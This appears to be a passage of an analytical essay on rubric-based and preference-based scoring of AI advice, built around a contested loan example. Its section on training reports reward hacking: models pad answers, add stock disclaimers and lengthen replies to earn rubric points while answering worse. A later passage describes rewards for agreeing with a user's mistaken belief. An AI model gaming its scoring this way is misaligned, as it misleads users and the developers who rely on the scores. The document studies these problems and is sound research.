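The 18.4-point gain shows that the level of a score depends heavily on how the author words the criteria. Some rise was inevitable, since a more general criterion is easier to meet. But the level hardly matters for training, because the optimizer compares responses to the same request. If the new wording raised every response's score by the same amount, the target would not change.

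The models' rankings changed somewhat. The top three and bottom three models kept their places, but GPT-5.4 climbed from ninth to fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from sixth to tenth. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Two small models both met 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria with positive weights. The rewriting made the criteria less dependent on one philosopher's line of argument but also less useful for distinguishing between answers.

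Gunjal and colleagues found something similar in training. A model trained with the same generic criteria for every request, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than one trained with rubrics written for each request. On contested questions, this leaves a rubric author choosing between criteria specific enough to guide training, which will often favour one side, and criteria that both sides accept, which almost any competent reply may fully meet.

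### What training does to a rubric

Optimization favors the easiest way to earn points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the result rubric exploitation, in which a model learns to score well on the criteria while violating their intent.

One route is compensation, where a response misses a critical criterion but recovers the points by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a weighted sum allows this. Suppose author 1 adds four one-point criteria to the loan rubric, bringing its total to 11 points: admitting that the decision is hard, suggesting a conversation, using short paragraphs and ending with encouragement.

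| Response | All criteria separate | Loans and refusal as one item |
|---|---|---|
| Names the loans, is warm, meets all four extras, gives no recommendation | 8/11 | 5/11 |
| Names the loans, is warm, advises refusing, meets no extras | 7/11 | 7/11 |

With separate criteria, the evasive reply scores higher, although author 1 considered the recommendation three times as important as any of the extras. The last column combines naming the loans and advising refusal into a single 6-point item, which a response earns only by doing both, and the order reverses. The paper discusses this kind of grouping as an alternative to the plain sum. Grouping protects what the author considers essential, so the target depends even more on the author.

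A model can also raise its rubric score by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues classified the criteria in their training rubrics and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded a response for containing something. Only 8.6 percent depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. During training on medical questions with the stronger judge, the share of "containing" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the others they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Responses also grew longer and made more incorrect claims. This fits the disagreement between judges. Those with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of requests, while those without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent.

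Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these patterns are correlations, but their explanation is still persuasive and would apply at least as strongly to advice. A rubric author can list what a reply about the loan should mention, but not every way it could be unwise. A model can satisfy the criterion "weighs the duty to a parent" by adding that family matters too.

A model can easily satisfy safety criteria in the same way. In these rubrics, items such as advising the user to see a healthcare provider carried 8.4 percent of the weight, and a stock disclaimer can earn those points. Suppose the rubric's author were the psychiatrist who wanted every response to say that it came from an AI. A model trained on that rubric would soon learn to include the reminder, but the rest of its reply might not reflect the psychiatrist's underlying concern that the user may be isolated.

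Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) changes the criteria and weights during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the initial rubric's intended requirements. Such methods may bring the score closer to what the author meant, but that aim gives no reason to add the duty to a parent to author 1's rubric.

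### When models write and apply the rubric

Few developers can pay philosophers or physicians to write criteria for every training request, so Gunjal and colleagues relied on models and reference answers. One question in their medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours of treatment. The reference answer is about 150 units, and the rubric makes that figure an essential criterion, with the same weight as applying the correct formula.

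A reference answer is meant to settle questions such as the correct dose. But the same dataset also contains 377 questions on medical ethics. If a reference answer takes one side of a contested case, a model that follows the same procedure may make that side's conclusion an essential criterion in the rubric, and every response that argues for the other side would then lose points.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of rubrics by training models on each and scoring them on HealthBench.

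| Who wrote the training rubrics | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| People | 34.8% |
| A model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| A model without reference answers | 32.0% |

When a model was given the reference answers, it wrote rubrics that trained models about as well as human-written ones did. Gunjal and colleagues take the drop in the last row as evidence that rubrics need expert guidance. Together with Lin's result, the drop also indicates that much of the standard is already in the reference answer. Whoever wrote that answer is therefore the main author of the standard, even if they never saw a rubric. A reference answer can also come from a stronger model, and then perhaps nobody ever decided what good advice on the question would be.

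Without a reference answer, the criteria reflect whatever the model tends to emphasize. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, criteria asking for a balanced framing of the dilemma appeared only in model rubrics 597 times and only in human rubrics 103 times. For criteria about a general duty or right, the counts were 31 and 101. If that pattern holds for advice, model-written rubrics would favour even-handed replies and give family duty less attention than philosophers do. They wouldn't necessarily favour vague replies, because criteria asking for concrete steps were also far more common in the model rubrics.

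The target can also reflect the judge's view. In the version of rubric training that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, the judge reads the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and returns one overall rating. The judge, rather than a formula, decides how much each criterion counts. In a separate comparison, removing the labels did not lower the score, which was 38.8 percent without them and 37.2 percent with them. The judge may have been weighting the criteria in its own way even when it had the labels.

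Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested how much the choice of judge matters under this kind of scoring. They trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The spread between judges was about as large as the gain from training with the least effective judge.

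This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the judge hardly matters, but the tasks differ. Lin's judges marked each criterion separately, usually with an official answer to compare against, and nobody trained a model on their marks. In training, a slight preference can grow over thousands of updates. With one judge, the share of responses that reached the 4,000-character cap rose from 4 percent before training to 97 percent after, although long answers were not among the criteria.

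Liu and colleagues could correct this with a length penalty. For another judge, the penalty cut the share of responses at the cap from 43 to 0.2 percent without lowering the score. By using it, the researchers added their own preference for shorter answers to the standard the model learned.

### The case for an author's view

Any scoring rule favours some standard, and a rubric at least puts that standard in writing. Someone who thinks author 1's rubric is callous can argue for removing the 3 points it gives for advising refusal. Pooled comparisons give critics nothing similar to dispute, because no rater chose the result and there is no written reason for it.

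Zhu and Lazar's critique illustrates this advantage. They checked the philosophers' criteria one at a time, found where the wording broke the benchmark's own rule, and measured how much the score changed when models reworded the criteria. They could do this only because Chiu and colleagues had published half of the dilemmas with their rubrics.

Rubric authors can also declare which standard they are using. For a separate set of 150 dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write criteria strictly within one of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. A score on one of these rubrics measures how well a response reasons by that theory, not whether the theory is right.

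In practice, inspection has limits. The medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released contains about 155,000 criteria, more than any critic will read, and a company may keep its rubrics private. When a judge returns one overall rating, critics can't tell how much each criterion counted, even if the rubric is public.

An author may also know things that a crowd doesn't. Most raters of the loan request will think about fairness and family. An experienced debt adviser may notice that repeated borrowing can be a sign of gambling, and add a criterion for asking what the money is for. If most raters overlook this, recruiting more of them won't help. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and finance, experts wrote the criteria and weighted them from −10 to 10. When experts checked the validity of the rubrics, they agreed 93.9 percent of the time.

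It is easier to accept a colleague's rubric as valid than to write the same one, so that figure probably overstates how interchangeable rubric authors are. In law and finance, however, much of a rubric concerns statutes, figures and professional practice, on which experts can correct one another. The debt adviser's knowledge supports a criterion about gambling in the same way, but it gives much less support to the 3 points for advising refusal. A second adviser with the same experience might know just as well that the father won't repay, and still award those 3 points for advice to help him.

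## Scoring methods that keep disagreement visible

In the loan example, the 55 percent of raters who put protection first gave 9 points to the advice to refuse (A) and 2 to the advice to help (B). The 45 percent who put family duty first did the reverse. Everyone gave 6 to the gentle limit (M) and 4 to the platitude (P). The mean for each response hides this split. To keep it visible, a developer can ask raters a different question, combine their answers by a different rule, or store the ratings for each standard separately. But once an optimizer uses the result, each method also favours some response over the others.

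### Asking what is acceptable and what is wise

Suppose raters say whether each response is acceptable, which takes at least 5 points, and whether it is wise, which takes at least 8.

| Response | Raters who accept it | Raters who call it wise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | 45% |
| M | 100% | 0% |
| P | 0% | 0% |

Maximising acceptance leads an optimizer towards M, while maximising the share of raters who call a response wise leads it towards A, even though 45 percent of raters find A unacceptable.

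Asking both questions shows that M is a middle answer, so the developer can look for better candidates before training. The developer loses this benefit by merging the two shares into one score. A scores 55 percent under any weighting, while M's score equals the weight on acceptance, so M wins again if that weight is above 55 percent.

A similar problem arises when developers check model judges, usually by comparing the judge with one "gold" label per item, such as the majority's rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied the problems that arise when an item has several reasonable ratings. A forced-choice form makes the rater pick one option, while a response-set form lets the rater mark every option that seems reasonable.

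Suppose a form asks whether a piece of advice is good, and 60 percent of raters answer yes. This could mean that 60 percent are sure it is good and 40 percent are sure it isn't, or that every rater finds both answers reasonable and 60 percent lean towards yes. A judge that answers no contradicts most raters in the first case but nobody in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these cases, even when no rater is careless, unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. Here, adding a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable would be enough.

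In the simulations, making raters pick a single answer often distorted the selection of a judge model more than careless errors did. Carelessness affects only the human ratings, so it changes the ranking of judges relatively little. But when two answers seem reasonable, people may usually pick one and the model the other, which makes a good judge look bad. One rating per item on a form that offered every combination of answers was as useful as three per item on a form that didn't.

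Guerdan and colleagues also compared five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The dataset contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who hadn't chosen "toxic" would still have found it a reasonable answer. The table shows how often two of the judges would agree with the raters on whether to suppress a comment.

| Assumed share of such raters | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
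|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Choosing the judge that agrees most with the majority label gives Claude in every row. At an assumed share of 30 percent, that choice is 34 percent worse than Mistral. But Mistral's rise from 0.06 to 1.00 suggests that it labels nearly every comment toxic. The table is therefore better evidence that the best judge depends on something the form didn't record than it is evidence that Mistral judges well. In a later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, forced-choice validation selected judges up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets.

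These experiments are about choosing a judge, not training a model on its scores. For advice, asking raters to mark every reasonable response amounts to asking them what is acceptable. Response sets can show whether a judge's verdicts fall within the raters' range of views, but a developer who rewards a model for staying within everyone's set still gets M.

### Protecting the least satisfied group

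To protect the smaller group, a developer might score each response by the average rating from whichever group likes it least. A and B then get 2, P gets 4 and M gets 6, so the rule selects M, the middle answer. It would do so even if 99 percent of raters favoured A, because the score doesn't depend on the size of the groups.

Without M among the candidates, this rule would select P, which nobody finds acceptable. M's win is also narrower than it looks, because if the model gave A half the time and B half the time, each group would rate its replies at 5.5 on average. If everyone had given M a 5, the rule would have favoured that mix.

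Someone must also define the groups. If each rater counts as a group, one careless low score can ruin a good response's overall score. The rule also needs more information from each rater than one paired choice. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater to choose the best of three responses can supply nearly all the missing information, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

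### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability so that raters do not, on balance, prefer any other response or mix of responses to the lottery. The calculation starts with the margin for each pair of responses, which is the percentage of raters who prefer the first minus the percentage who prefer the second.

| | Against A | Against B | Against M | Against P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
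| A | 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| B | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| M | −10 | +10 | 0 | +100 |
| P | −10 | +10 | −100 | 0 |

A lottery passes the test if its responses' margins, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero or more against every possible opponent. A lottery that always gives A passes because A's row contains no negative number. One that always gives M fails by 10 points against A, and an even mix of A and M fails by 5. Any probability on a response other than A makes the total against A negative, so the only maximal lottery gives A every time. M's unanimous win over P put M first in the pooled count, but that win can't help M here, and adding more platitudes wouldn't either.

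A maximal lottery spreads its probability over several responses when no response beats every other by majority. Suppose 40 percent of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, 20 percent rank them Y, Z, X, and 40 percent rank them Z, X, Y. In pairwise comparisons, 80 percent prefer X to Y, 60 percent prefer Y to Z, and 60 percent prefer Z to X. The maximal lottery selects X with probability 0.2, Y with probability 0.2 and Z with probability 0.6. These probabilities balance the wins and losses against each response. Against X, for example, Y loses by 60 percentage points with probability 0.2 and Z wins by 20 points with probability 0.6, so the two results cancel out. Z is selected 60 percent of the time although only 40 percent of raters rank it first, so a maximal lottery doesn't necessarily represent each group of raters in proportion to its size.

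A language model can write endless responses, so nobody can list all the margins. Nash learning from human feedback approaches the same target through training:

1. Developers train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. It doesn't give either response a score of its own.
2. The model under training writes a response, and an opponent, typically a version of the same model, writes a rival.
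3. The preference model predicts which response raters would prefer, and the update makes winning responses more likely.
4. Training continues against new opponents until none can expect to win more than half the time.

In the loan example, a model that always gave M would lose 55 percent of its comparisons with an opponent that gave A, so training would move it towards A. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model leaves some probability on other responses.

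Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this kind of training on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They simulated 2,048 choices between colours and trained one copy with an ordinary reward model and another with a method that approximates a maximal lottery. One test used their example of red, blue and green, in which blue is the majority winner but red wins the pooled count.

| Simulated raters | Ordinary reward model | Lottery method |
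|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths favour blue, two-fifths red | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same raters, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose preferences form a cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the experiment used one prompt, three one-word answers and simulated raters who were always consistent. It doesn't show how well the method would work on written advice.

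The lottery also has theoretical support. Halpern and colleagues report that if each rater makes one comparison and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, no method can guarantee a substantially smaller worst-case loss in raters' average benefit than the lottery does. When raters' choices follow their preferences closely, the worst case for ordinary reward learning is at least about twice as bad as the lottery's. The lottery can still do worse on a particular request. In the loan example, it selects A, whose mean rating is 5.85, while ordinary reward learning selects M, whose mean is 6.00.

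For contested advice, the lottery mostly has the strengths and weaknesses of majority rule. It reveals a cycle, but if a model always gives A, its answers don't show that 45 percent favour B.

### Drawing a standard at random

A developer could instead draw a rater at random and give the response that rater ranks first. A then appears 55 percent of the time, B 45 percent, and M never. This rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, also gives raters no reason to misreport their favourite, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn, and the developer then gives the response they ranked first.

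Halpern and colleagues describe a way to train for something similar, in which developers fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match how raters split on each pair of responses. In the loan example, one reward model for each group, weighted 55 to 45, would match the split on every pair exactly, which no single reward model could do. Developers then train a version of the language model on each reward model and sample among the versions. Halpern and colleagues say this sampling preserves diversity over repeated use and can be particularly valuable in creative work.

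Variety is less useful to someone who needs one piece of advice. A person who asked about the loan twice might hear "refuse" and then "help", without learning why the answers differ. Compared with always giving A, the random rule lowers the chance that a randomly chosen rater calls a reply wise from 55 to 50.5 percent (0.55² + 0.45²). But the smaller group gets advice it considers wise 45 percent of the time instead of never.

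The rule also reproduces dangerous views in proportion to their support. If one rater in a hundred favours advice that could endanger a suicidal user, the model will give that advice in about one in a hundred replies. A developer would have to remove unacceptable responses first. But if the developer keeps only the responses that every rater accepts, M is the only one left in the loan example.

### Adding a response that both groups call wise

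The choice of rule matters differently when the pool also contains a real compromise, such as the offer to pay one of the father's bills, which every rater scores 8.

| Rule | Target among A, B, M and P | Target with the bill offer added |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accept it | M | Tie between M and the bill offer |
| Share who call it wise | A | Bill offer |
| Rating from the least satisfied group | M | Bill offer |
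| Maximal lottery | A | A |
| Random choice of standard | A 55%, B 45% | A 55%, B 45% |

The maximal lottery still selects A because the 55 percent of raters who give A a 9 slightly prefer it to the bill offer. Random choice never selects the bill offer because it is nobody's favourite. Both rules avoid the middle answer, M, but they also pass over a response that every rater calls wise. Protecting the least satisfied group selects the bill offer, and it selects M only when the pool has nothing better.

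A developer who uses that rule therefore needs to put more effort into the candidates than into the rule. The acceptance question has a different weakness because it leaves the bill offer and the gentle limit tied, whereas asking what is wise separates them.

### Ratings labelled by standard

Jafari and colleagues propose keeping experts' clinical outlooks separate by having experts state their framework before scoring, so that each rating carries a label. In the loan example, A's record would show a score of 9 from raters who put protection first and a score of 2 from those who put family duty first. Somebody would still have to decide how to use the labels to set a target from this record.

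The proposal is untested, since the psychiatrists described their outlooks only after scoring. The framework an expert declares beforehand might not predict how they score responses. Researchers could test this by recruiting several experts for each framework. If experts who declare the same framework agree no more than those who declare different ones, the labels are of little use.

Jafari and colleagues also recommend calculating reliability for each dimension and averaging scores only where it is adequate. This would leave little to average in their own data. Even for the mean of all three psychiatrists' scores, the highest intraclass correlation was 0.556, for active listening, which is only "fair" on the scale they used. The method would at least stop developers from averaging scores for boundaries, where the psychiatrists agreed least.

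For items that divide experts, Jafari and colleagues suggest human review or more conservative behaviour by the model. A human reviewer can read both sides' reasons. Conservative behaviour, however, sets a new target for the model, which in the loan example might be giving P or declining to advise. Jafari and colleagues also warn that escalating too readily can end a supportive conversation, which may do most harm to people with little access to professional care.

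Escalation would also be hard to limit to the most serious cases, because the psychiatrists' scores deviated almost as much for low-severity messages (0.512 points on average) as for high-severity ones (0.552). A cut-off that caught most of the serious messages would probably catch many of the mild ones too.

When a tool has a known purpose, as a crisis hotline does, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose framework suits that purpose. With a general-purpose model, there is no way to know in advance whether the next user will be curious about coping strategies or in danger. The researchers leave open how a model could choose a framework during a conversation.

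### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that makes explicit how raters are weighted. It was applied to online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The system learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment nobody has rated. The designer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly among four ethnic groups. For each comment, the system repeatedly draws a jury of raters with that makeup and averages their predicted ratings, then reports the median of those averages.

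Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury. Compared with the mix of raters in the original dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed the classification of 14 percent of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier trained on combined ratings. The standard classifier makes the same prediction for everyone, so some improvement was likely. But modelling individuals also improved predictions of the combined ratings, reducing the average error from 0.41 to 0.27.

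These results come from a system trained to classify comments, not to write advice. Suppose a similar system could predict the loan raters' scores perfectly, and a developer ranked the responses by its jury average. With seven protection-first jurors out of twelve, A would average (7 × 9 + 5 × 2) / 12, or 6.08, just above M's 6.

| Protection-first jurors | Duty-first jurors | Target |
|---|---|---|
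| 7 | 5 | A |
| 6 | 6 | M |
| 5 | 7 | B |

Changing one juror can change which answer the jury selects, and an evenly balanced jury selects the middle one. A developer who balances the jury to be fair to both sides may therefore get a response that neither side considers wise.

Others can at least inspect the designer's choice of jury, because the system displays how the predicted jurors voted and can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. A critic could use this to show how much a decision depends on a single seat. Gordon and colleagues claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", since a developer could also choose a jury to get a desired result.

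For scoring advice, seats based on people's declared standards would work better than seats based on demographic traits, but only if those standards predict how people score. Two women of the same age and background may disagree about what children owe their parents.

### Scoring by the user's own standard

Developers could avoid choosing a panel by giving each user the reply that fits that user's own standard. Users who put protection first would get reply A, and those who put duty first would get reply B. If users share the raters' standards, they would all give the reply they get a 9 and call it wise. No other method discussed here does as well on the loan example.

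Halpern and colleagues describe methods for such personalisation that don't need a separate model for every user. The methods represent each person as a mixture of shared reward components, estimated from a few preferences. They also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people receive and reinforce their existing views, and they note calls to limit it.

Suppose a user says that family comes first and is sure that the father will repay this time. A reply that agrees on both points will please the user and score high, even though the father's record is evidence against repayment. People can reasonably differ on whether family comes first, but an estimate of whether the father will repay should depend on the evidence. If the score comes only from the user's reaction, the optimizer can't distinguish agreement with the user's values from agreement with the user's prediction.

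To reduce this risk, a developer could ask other people who share the user's standard to judge the reply. A rater who also puts family first but has no stake in this loan may be more willing than the user to say that the father won't repay. Raters can share the user's values without agreeing with the user's conclusion, as some advisors in Park and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Advice that states its condition

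A response can instead leave the choice of standard to the user. For example, it could say that if keeping the relationship matters most to you, you should lend only what you can afford to lose, and if protecting your savings matters most, you should refuse and explain why. Showing the user several replies, each based on a different standard, would have a similar effect.

Whether raters would call such advice wise depends on how they treat the part written for somebody else. Suppose each rater would give 9 to the branch that fits their standard and 2 to the other. If the overall score is a weighted average, with a weight w on their own branch, it equals

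9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w

Equal weights give the response 5.5, which is lower than M's score. The response reaches 8 only if w is at least 6/7, or about 86 percent. Raters with different standards could therefore each call the response wise if they mostly ignore the other branch, or if they don't mark that branch down because they think the choice belongs to the user.

Some raters will reject that last idea. A person who believes that children must help their parents, whatever they feel, will object to the words "if keeping the relationship matters most to you" because that condition treats a duty as a preference. Conditional advice therefore relies on a standard of its own, that users may decide for themselves what matters. That standard is hard to defend when one of the options is dangerous, as when someone asks whether to return to a violent partner.

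Conditional advice can also be the middle answer in another form. "If you feel comfortable lending, do so, and if not, set a limit" leaves the user to answer their own question. Conditional advice helps only if the user can tell which condition holds and each branch says what to do. When a condition depends on the user's values, they often can't tell whether it holds, because people tend to ask for advice when they care about both sides. Conditions about facts are easier to check. For example, the person asking about the loan probably knows whether losing the money would mean missing the rent.

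Developers could score the branches separately by stating the standard in the question. For example, they might ask raters whether the advice to lend a small sum is wise if this person cares most about keeping the relationship. Raters who disagree about duty may well agree on that answer. Where they still disagree, they may be assuming different facts, such as how much the person can afford to lose. The ratings would then show whether each branch suits the person it is meant for, without settling how much a parent's request ought to count.
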